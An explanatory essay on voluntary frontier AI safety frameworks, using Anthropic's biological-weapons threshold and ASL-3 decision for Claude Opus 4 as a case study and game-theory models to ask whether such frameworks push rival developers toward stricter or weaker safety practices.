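# Do Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks Start a Race to the Top?

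## What is a voluntary AI safety framework?

A voluntary AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, and what precautions it will take if a model turns out to be dangerous. Most companies that publish one are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework.

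METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks by December 2025, from the five developers above and Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, twenty companies had by then promised governments that they would publish one.

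Much of the argument about frameworks is about how one developer's framework affects its competitors. In a race to the top, one developer's stricter practices lead its rivals to become stricter too. In a race to the bottom, developers weaken their safeguards to avoid falling behind less careful rivals. Anthropic (2026) listed a race to the top among the things it had hoped its first framework would start.

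### Thresholds and if-then commitments

Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The developer makes an if-then commitment that specified safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a specified capability. This lets a company make promises about models that do not exist yet. In 2023, nobody had a model that could help build a biological weapon, so a developer had little reason to pay for defences suited to one, but it could still say what it would do once such a model existed.

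Frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies use different names for their thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", but the thresholds can describe similar capabilities. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent also concerns help for people with only basic training.

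All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe safeguards on the use of a model, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the document. Eleven describe security for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without its safeguards. Fewer make the harder promises. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, and a dangerous model can look harmless if testers don't do this. Three of the twelve, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, have no capability thresholds. An outsider who knows only that a developer has a framework therefore knows rather little about what it includes.

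Even the if-then commitments are often loose. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, likened them to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a technology company releases to learn what is wrong with it. He thought this defensible because mature methods could take decades to develop. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of accidents, but there is no record of AI-assisted weapons attacks to base calculations on. The drawback is that a company may be unable to tell from the wording whether it has crossed a threshold.

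### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic ran into this difficulty with biological weapons in 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a threshold for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Anthropic applied baseline protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), to models below the threshold and had to apply stricter ones, ASL-3, to models above it.

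The procedure began with a quick check of whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. A model that met either condition got a comprehensive assessment. Staff had to map the likely routes to misuse, test the model with its safety training removed because an attacker might remove it, and forecast how much its results could improve before the next round of testing. The company had to show that the model was well short of the threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it.

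Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was the first model for which the company could not make that case. The test closest to the wording of the threshold was a trial with human participants. According to Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model's release, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

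The control group scored 25% on average, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divides each model group's score by the control score to get what it calls uplift, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, the company put the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8, and significant additional risk at 5 or more.

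Opus 4 therefore scored below the lower line, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That seems right, given how small the groups were. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 plans would have produced an uplift of about 2.9, and Anthropic reported each group's average with a spread of 13 points either way. On the other hand, every participant made critical errors, and a written plan is weak evidence that someone could carry out an attack, which also takes materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill.

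The remaining tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign that ASL-3 was necessary, and 0.72 on the other, in a middle range where more evidence was needed. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the threshold for concern of 27. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists tested the model for three days and found substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers.

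Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying the policy out, had to weigh all this. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the underlying report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, but they did not need any outsider's agreement. Anthropic chose to release Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* calls the step a precaution, since the company had not determined that the model needed the stricter standard, and says the company might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that the model did not need that standard.

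Anthropic added safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. To limit misuse, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read what users type and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material as it appears. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past a model's restrictions and let an attacker extract long chains of instructions. They are not meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up. To prevent theft, the company added more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and a cap on outgoing data makes it slow to copy files as large as a frontier model. The standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not by a state programme that specifically targets the company.

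If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic could have used interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that, its policy called for withdrawing the model or deleting the weights, depending on which protection was missing. The company would also have had to pause training of any model of equal or greater capability until the security standard was in place. It expected to need the harsher steps rarely, if ever.

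The threshold remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but now covers only chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The company still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, lists this among the commitments that hold whatever competitors do. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. For these models, Anthropic plans to extend the same protections to more kinds of use and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers.

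More testing has not made the risk easier to judge. Anthropic wrote that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests could not establish that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty was enough to trigger the company's own safeguards, but Anthropic conceded that it was a weak argument for asking other developers or governments to act.

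This much testing is not typical either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Anthropic was the only one with a reported trial of this sort.

### What "voluntary" means

Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the tests, set the cutoff at 2.8, judged the results and picked the safeguards. In practice, "voluntary" mostly means that the company writes the framework, interprets it and can revise it.

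The formal duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer include interpreting the policy, and the company also assesses its own compliance. After the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed several lapses, including a round of evaluations finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk, and in the next version of the policy it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, and rushed testing may well be worse testing, but the company itself found the lapses, judged how serious they were and changed the rule.

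Companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026. Small edits can also matter. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic amended the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. These are, broadly, employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse a model through a jailbreak than through a theft by one of a few employees. That may be correct, but Anthropic could make the change without outside approval.

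Anthropic's 2026 policy includes some internal checks. The board must approve changes after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Employees can report violations anonymously, and roughly once a year a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. These rules make any weakening of the policy visible, but they don't prevent it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and argued that it rests on trust because Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

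The same freedom allows a company to do more than its framework requires. Anthropic's 2026 policy lets the company pause in situations the text does not cover. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

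"Voluntary" is no longer entirely accurate, because some laws now require these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one, and New York and the European Union have rules in the same area. Anthropic meets such requirements through separate compliance documents and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The California law requires developers to describe the thresholds they use but lets them choose those thresholds. "Voluntary" therefore still fairly describes how the frameworks began and much of what companies put in them.

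## How is one company's framework supposed to change what its rivals do?

Anthropic was talking about a race to the top before it had a framework. In July 2023, Dario Amodei (2023), the company's chief executive, told the US Senate that the safety measures in its Claude 2 model contributed to such a race, and that he hoped they would inspire others in the industry to raise their standards. When Anthropic (2023) announced its framework two months later, it gave a more specific reason for this hope: if all frontier developers adopted similar policies, competitive incentives would be "directly channeled into solving safety problems".

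If every developer made if-then commitments like Anthropic's, the one that solved its safety problems first could also move on to more powerful models first, so companies would have a commercial reason to work on safety. But a developer without such commitments could move on without solving its safety problems.

Anthropic's co-founders also had a simpler hope, that rivals would follow their example. Jared Kaplan said in October 2023, in City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*, that he hoped competitors would embrace similar policies. About a week later, at the British government's AI Safety Summit, Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, said he wanted companies and countries to build on each other's ideas, and governments to turn the best parts into a system of testing and audits. This version doesn't require every developer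 to adopt a framework at once, but rivals still need a reason to follow.

### What the authors were hoping for

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that set out the idea in public, METR (then called ARC Evals) said it expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while developers learned from using them. Eventually, regulators could draw on tested practices and hire the people who had run them. METR did not think voluntary commitments would be enough on their own. It also worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, so it suggested that developers include an exception for that situation and say openly if they used it.

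Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these frameworks and later joined Anthropic, where he led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) listed three original goals. Frameworks would push companies to work urgently on safeguards, let them try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about how dangerous AI systems were becoming. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

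None of Karnofsky's three goals is simply to make rivals copy a framework, and the first could succeed in an industry with only one company. Anthropic separately listed a race to the top, along with pressure on its own staff, agreement about risks, and cooperation with governments on safeguards too difficult for one company. A framework could therefore do some good even if no rival responded.

Karnofsky used to think that companies would compete over the text of their policies, and that better text would lead to better behaviour. He now expects some companies to do good work because their employees believe in it, and others to match whatever parts of that work outsiders can see.

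The people making these arguments have a stake in them. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, as he noted in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 podcast interview. The argument also gives a safety-minded company a reason to keep building frontier models, since rivals are unlikely to copy a company that is losing. Anthropic's co-founders made this point in a video conversation, where one called it self-defeating to "nobly fail" for the sake of safety. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. He thought the delay had real commercial costs. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, and rivals can't copy a delay that isn't public.

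### Customers and staff

A developer has a strong reason to improve if it loses enough customers to safer rivals. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses that cared a lot about whether a model did anything unpredictable or made up facts. In the co-founders' video, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said customers often reported choosing Claude because it was safer.

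Customers mostly see a different kind of safety from the kind frameworks cover. A bank will notice if a model invents figures, but it can't easily find out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or how well the developer guards the weights. If either went wrong, most of the harm would fall on others. The bank might take a good framework as a sign that the developer is careful in general, but that is a much weaker reason to switch suppliers.

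Safeguards against severe risks can even drive customers away. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic has had to deal with requests for exemptions from its weapons classifiers and complaints when they block legitimate work. A biology company whose work is repeatedly blocked might prefer a rival without these classifiers. Customer demand is therefore poor evidence for a race to the top in protection against biological weapons, even though it is decent evidence for one in reliability.

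Employees and job candidates can see more, because candidates can ask how a company makes decisions and employees can check whether it follows its own policy. Karnofsky argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that if a company recruits better because people think it is responsible, its rivals have to compete for that reputation too. The rivals might come up with safeguards that the first company had not thought of. A company that lagged behind would lose candidates at first, and then perhaps some of its staff.

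A framework is only a small part of that reputation, though. Karnofsky said he would show a potential recruit a list of twenty things Anthropic had done, and would never tell someone to join because of the framework alone. He also predicted that competitors would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they could attract recruits who wanted to work at the frontier and win. A safety practice is therefore more likely to help with recruitment if it doesn't make the company look slow.

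Recruitment could also backfire. Karnofsky thinks most of a framework's effect depends on having some people inside the company who take it seriously. If those people leave a careless developer for a careful one, the careless developer loses the employees most likely to argue for change. Their leaving can push that developer to change only if its managers notice the departures and want to prevent more.

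### Embarrassment

Journalists, researchers and campaigners can embarrass a company by comparing it with its rivals, provided the published information is detailed enough. A company that compares poorly loses reputation, and possibly some of the goodwill of the public and politicians.

Karnofsky thinks a company that has publicly described a standard as part of safe development will not want the embarrassment of falling short of it, even if the commitment is not binding. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and a roadmap of its safety goals. Karnofsky conceded that nothing in the policy forces these documents to be good, but he hopes that if other companies publish them too, a thin report will look embarrassing beside a thorough one. He added that how much this matters depends on how worried people are about AI in general.

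Karnofsky has seen a similar approach work for farm animals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described campaigns for cage-free eggs funded by Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded. Campaigners asked grocers and fast food companies to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs, and sometimes a protest by about ten people was enough. Once some companies had pledged, others followed especially quickly. Companies kept perhaps half of the pledges or more, and campaigners put further pressure on companies that broke theirs. Karnofsky stressed that this only worked because the change was cheap.

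AI companies may be harder to embarrass in this way. A cage-free pledge fits in one sentence, and an outsider can check it by finding out where a company buys its eggs. A safety framework can run to dozens of pages, and much of the evidence about whether a developer follows it stays inside the company. A developer could publish a weak framework and still stay off a list of companies without one. Openness also gives critics more evidence. Anthropic attracted scrutiny by disclosing its late evaluations, whereas a company that published nothing about its testing schedule could miss a deadline unnoticed. Comparing companies may therefore reward secrecy unless the people doing it also penalise companies for omissions.

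### Proof that a safeguard is affordable

A developer can also change what its rivals do by making a safeguard cheaper. Karnofsky listed this first among his strategies in the 80,000 Hours interview. His example was Anthropic's classifiers, which took a good deal of effort to get working and then more to make cheap and practical enough for other companies to adopt. Anthropic also had to fit the classifiers into its production systems and make sure that partners offering its models on other platforms used them. A rival that adopts classifiers later can avoid some of Anthropic's mistakes.

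Once a developer has shown that a safeguard works in a popular product, its rivals can no longer say that the safeguard is impossible or would ruin their business. Regulators, company boards and critics can all cite this example. Karnofsky found that policymakers care enormously about which practices are feasible without slowing the industry down, and he expects it to be much easier to require something developers already do. Rivals that haven't adopted the safeguard might later be legally required to do so.

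For this, outsiders need to know what the safeguard costs and whether the developer is still competitive. They can judge competitiveness fairly well from the developer's products and sales, but usually have to take its word on cost. Anthropic said it had introduced its ASL-3 protections "at reasonable costs", without giving a figure.

Rivals may also adopt a safeguard without any pressure if it has few drawbacks for them. Developers widely adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Karnofsky counts it as a safety measure that spread, but acknowledges that some people see it as a commercial innovation because it made models more useful. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence of whether developers would adopt a safeguard that made their products worse.

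This channel is weakest for the most expensive safeguards, because a company cannot show that a safeguard is affordable if it cannot afford it itself. Anthropic warned that protections for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that a developer could not currently protect its model weights from top-priority attacks by the most capable state hackers.

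### A shared vocabulary and a yardstick

Frameworks also give people a common way to talk about responsible conduct. METR wanted every policy to cover the same questions, including which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with current protections and how others could check that the developer was keeping its word. Anthropic made its framework easier to explain by modelling its safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

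A legislator or journalist can use this vocabulary to ask every company the same questions. An Anthropic co-founder recalled explaining the policy to US senators after the company had spent thousands of hours on it. He said it involved making the model safe and hard to steal. The senators thought this sounded completely normal and asked, "Are you telling me not everyone does this?"

Anthropic was hoping for that reaction, but it is different from a rival adopting the policy. Matching means that a rival adopts a safety practice because another developer has. Norm-setting means that people start to judge companies by the practice, including companies that don't follow it. If the senators went on to question a developer that had no framework, the policy would have become a standard for them even if that developer never wrote a framework of its own.

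Matching and norm-setting can each happen without the other. A rival might copy a classifier because it works well, without anyone criticising the companies that lack one. Or critics might condemn a developer for having no framework, and it might carry on as before. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar objection when he says that a race to the top leaves out developers who never join. Showing matching requires a link between one company's practice and another's, while showing norm-setting requires examples of customers, critics or lawmakers applying the standard to a company that has not met it. Anthropic later claimed that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, which is a claim about matching.

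Norm-setting gives a lot of influence to the company that writes the first framework, since it chooses which risks to cover and how to describe them. Anthropic wrote in late 2023 that it hoped its policy would guide other frontier developers and serve as a prototype for regulation. METR expected outsiders to demand higher standards than developers had set for themselves. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practices would be the minimum for regulation if governments were keen to act, but thought they might be the best available if governments were not. In the second case, a company's first attempt could remain the standard for a long time.

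### Telling matching from a common cause

Two developers can end up with similar policies because one matched the other or because both responded to a common cause, such as a government request. Four tests help distinguish these explanations, although none is conclusive.

A company can match a practice only after learning about it, so one test of influence is whether rivals' frameworks came later. In the co-founders' video, one of them relies on this test when pointing out that the three most prominent AI companies had frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's. But a common cause can also produce one policy after another, and publication dates can be misleading. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its post, yet in its announcement Anthropic credits METR with originating the approach and inspiring Anthropic's own.

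Similar text or design is stronger evidence that one company borrowed from another when the similarity is unusual. Any two companies worried about biological weapons will probably test for that risk, but they are less likely to choose the same odd phrase or arbitrary number independently. Both could still have taken it from a third party. METR was advising several organisations on these policies in 2023, so two similar frameworks might both have come from its advice.

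If a company openly credits a competitor for its decision to adopt a framework, that is strong evidence of matching, since the company has little to gain by saying so. Silence is much weaker evidence against matching, because companies like to present their policies as the product of their own principles. They might also credit a government to please it.

If a law, a scandal or a large customer was already pushing developers towards a practice, they might have adopted it without a rival's example. Such pressure existed in September 2023, when METR noted that Britain's technology secretary and a California state senator were already discussing responsible scaling. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea and said that all frontier developers should adopt such policies. A developer that published a framework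 that autumn could have been responding to Anthropic, METR or a minister.

The tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a developer called Northgate announces in March that two employees must approve any access to its model weights, and that each approval expires after 37 hours. In April, a government department makes two-person approval a condition of its AI contracts. In June, a rival called Calder introduces two-person approval, also with a 37-hour limit, and says it did so to qualify for the contracts.

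The order of events is consistent with matching, and the 37-hour limit is hard to explain unless Calder had seen Northgate's policy or both had copied the same source. But Calder's stated reason and the new contract condition both suggest that the government caused the change. Most likely, Calder acted because of the government and took the design from Northgate. If so, Northgate influenced the details of the rule, but Calder would probably have introduced some version of two-person approval even without Northgate's example.

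It would help to know whether developers that don't sell to the government also introduced the rule, and where the department got the idea. If those developers did introduce it, Northgate's example probably mattered more than the contracts did. If the department's officials had read Northgate's policy and decided that every supplier should meet the same standard, then Northgate did change Calder's behaviour, but through the government's requirements.

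## When does competition make developers safer, and when less safe?

Customers, employees and critics can push a developer to be more cautious, but the fear of falling behind pushes it to move faster. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show which pressure will be stronger. The example below uses invented numbers for how well each company does overall.

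Northgate and Calder, the imaginary developers from the last section, are each about to train a new model. Each can be Careful and finish its tests and safeguards before release, or be Fast and skip some of that work to release sooner. Neither knows what the other will choose. The table lists Northgate's payoff first.

| | Calder is Careful | Calder is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate is Careful | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
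| Northgate is Fast | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both companies are Careful, they split the market and accidents are rare. If both are Fast, they still split the market, but accidents are more common and both do worse. If only one is Fast, it takes customers from its Careful rival.

Northgate does better by being Fast whatever Calder does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if Calder is Careful, and 2 instead of 1 if Calder is Fast. Calder faces the same choice, so both are Fast and get 2 each, although both would have got 4 if both had been Careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both than if they had both chosen differently.

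Publishing a safety framework doesn't solve this problem. Even if Northgate fully believed Calder's promise to be Careful, Northgate would still gain by being Fast.

### A penalty for racing alone

Now suppose that customers, employees or critics punish a company that is Fast while its rival is Careful. Call the cost of this penalty t, so that a company racing alone gets 5 − t. Northgate thinks there is a probability p that Calder will be Careful. On average, it can expect:

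- from being Careful, 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- from being Fast, (5 − t)p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p − tp

Northgate should be Careful when p × t is greater than 1, where p is the probability it assigns to Calder being Careful and t is the penalty. Because p can't be more than 1, the penalty has to be larger than 1. If the penalty is 2, Northgate should be Careful when p is above one half, and if the penalty is 4, when p is above one quarter.

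When t is 2, the companies are in an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each wants to be Careful if it is confident enough that the other will be. If both are Careful or both are Fast, neither can gain by switching alone. The same two companies, with the same customers and critics, could therefore race to the top or to the bottom, depending on what they expect of each other. A believable framework can now change a rival's behaviour because it raises p, while a broken promise lowers p.

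This penalty applies only when the rival is Careful. If both companies are Fast, customers have no careful company to switch to and critics have no good example to cite. A law could avoid this problem by fining every Fast company slightly more than 1, which would make Careful the better choice even for a company that expected its rival to race.

### A third developer that always races

Suppose a third developer has no framework and is always Fast. When Northgate and Calder are both Careful, each loses business worth d to this developer and so gets 4 − d. Careful is now the better choice when p × (t − d) is greater than 1.

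If t is 2 and d is 0.5, Northgate needs p to be above two thirds. If d is 1, no value of p is high enough, because Careful and Fast would both give Northgate 3 even if it were certain that Calder would be Careful, and any doubt would make Fast the better choice. The penalty would have to rise to 3 to bring the required probability back to one half.

Only the business that the outsider wins because the other two are Careful counts towards d. If the outsider took the same amount whatever they did, all their payoffs would fall equally and their choices wouldn't change. A weak developer far behind the frontier may therefore matter little, but one that can win customers during a short delay matters a lot. The example also makes caution easier by assuming that the outsider takes nothing extra from a company that is Careful alone. If it took d from that company too, p × t would have to exceed 1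 + d.

These results depend on several other assumptions. The companies choose once, have only two options, know the payoffs and care only about their own. Being Careful always slows a company down. Harm to the public affects the payoffs only if it also hurts the companies. In the basic game, both companies prefer a careful industry to a fast one.

Real developers choose again with each new model, which can make caution easier to sustain. Suppose there is no penalty and no outsider, and each company stays Careful until the other goes Fast, then goes Fast forever. A company that goes Fast first gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of the 4 it would get each round if both stayed Careful. Staying Careful is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one third. With an outsider and d at 1, that chance has to be above two thirds. The threat of going Fast in response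 only works if each company can see what the other has done.

### What enforces caution?

The published models differ most in what happens to a developer that breaks its word. Nothing happens to it in the bleakest model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

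A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to a rival. Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, these effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

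With μ and enmity e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams but only reduces it to 60% for five. More information can increase the risk, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. In the first two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% whether the teams learn their own capabilities or each other's.

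Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could build trust, merge or agree to be safer, but their model has no way to enforce an agreement. It also describes a single decisive race, which poorly fits companies that release new models every few months and need to keep their customers.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They used the same kind of two-player game as the example above and argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, which raises p. Four changes to the payoffs in the table also help: making joint caution more rewarding, lone caution less damaging to the cautious company, racing alone less profitable, or joint racing more harmful to the companies.

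Here customers, courts and regulators supply much of the enforcement. Askell and colleagues thought this enforcement was the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though reaching the market early is valuable. They also considered industries that police themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants for the American industry, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme for chemical companies. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

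The paper also notes that repeated dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. But if AI advanced too quickly for existing rules and courts to keep up, developers might be back in something like a one-off game. The paper lists factors that would help companies cooperate but doesn't estimate how strong each one is in practice. It also assumes that going first brings at least a moderate advantage. Without that advantage, companies have less reason to cut corners.

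*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes punishment in its model of an AI race. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. The winner gets a large prize, but a developer that took risks may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

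If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, safe behaviour spreads without any help when the chance of a disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, developers earn more as a group by taking the risk. Between these thresholds, they would earn more as a group if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. In general, when an unsafe developer is s times as fast as a safe one, the thresholds are 1 − 1/(3s) and 1 − 1/s.

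The model then adds an agreement to be safe, which takes effect only if both developers accept it. If one developer breaks the agreement, the other can slow it down by giving up some of its own speed. In a second version, an outside institution slows the violator instead. A developer that never agrees faces no punishment.

In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers make agreements, keep them and punish cheats. They also skip precautions when a rival refuses to agree, so the rival can't take advantage of their caution. Agreements work less well if punishing a cheat harms the punisher nearly as much as the cheat. Some developers then sign agreements and break them.

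This is evidence for agreements stronger than today's safety frameworks. Developers in the model can refuse an agreement, but they can't rewrite it after signing. A real company can revise its own framework, and its rivals have no direct power to slow it down if it does. The model also leaves out the public and assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, which is why a 30% chance of one can count as good for the group.

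People may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simplified AI race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more at first, but they raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

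The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. When they then looked for other patterns among 338 participants, they found that the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. The opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 80% for a player who had just played safely and was level in the race. This fits the idea that a developer's caution depends on what it expects from its rival.

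The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safely, being ahead was associated with safer play, but the effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one.

### Do the rivals want a truce?

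Karnofsky doubts that a prisoner's dilemma describes the current situation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He added that this could change, and he didn't name the companies.

A company that sees a rival's pause as an opportunity may still be in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the first table, where Calder gains by racing when Northgate is Careful. Karnofsky's objection is stronger if Calder would reject a joint pause even with a guarantee that Northgate would keep to it. A company in second place might reject one because it could keep the company in second place.

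We can test this by lowering Calder's payoff from joint caution from 4 to 1.5 and keeping the penalty at 2, this time without a third developer. If Northgate is Careful, Calder gets 3 by being Fast, after the penalty, and only 1.5 by being Careful. If Northgate is Fast, Calder gets 2 by being Fast and 1 by being Careful. Calder therefore races in either case. Northgate expects this and races too, although it would still prefer both companies to be Careful.

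More trust wouldn't help, since Calder would race even if it were certain Northgate would be Careful. The penalty would have to exceed 3.5 to change Calder's choice. Repeating the game wouldn't help either, because Calder prefers a race to a truce, so Northgate can't deter it by threatening to race.

From the outside, this looks the same as a prisoner's dilemma, because both companies race. But better monitoring and mutual promises can help only if both companies want a truce. If Calder doesn't, someone has to change its payoffs, perhaps through a law or by convincing it that racing is more dangerous than it thinks. Offering a close follower a joint pause that it could verify would be a good way to find out which situation applies. Karnofsky gave his own judgement of how such companies see a pause, without evidence about any particular company.

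A more recent model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), suggests that a leader can sometimes pause without losing too much, even if its rival uses the pause to catch up. In the model, two companies can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Progress in safety research and institutions steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. If the leading company goes beyond that level, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

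When racing carries little risk, both companies race. When the risk is high, they can hold their progress to the safe level (pacing), and racing forever is no longer stable. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, as in an assurance game. This middle range of risk runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress relative to the companies' top speed, α is how strongly a company's profits grow with its own progress, and β is how strongly they shrink with its rival's.

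In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2, β is 1 and the risk is 0.9, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Two companies that start level would each get about 0.40 from pacing together and 0.34 from racing, measured against their starting profits. But a company with a small lead over a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The leader would gain if both companies agreed to pace, but it loses slightly by slowing down for a rival that will never agree.

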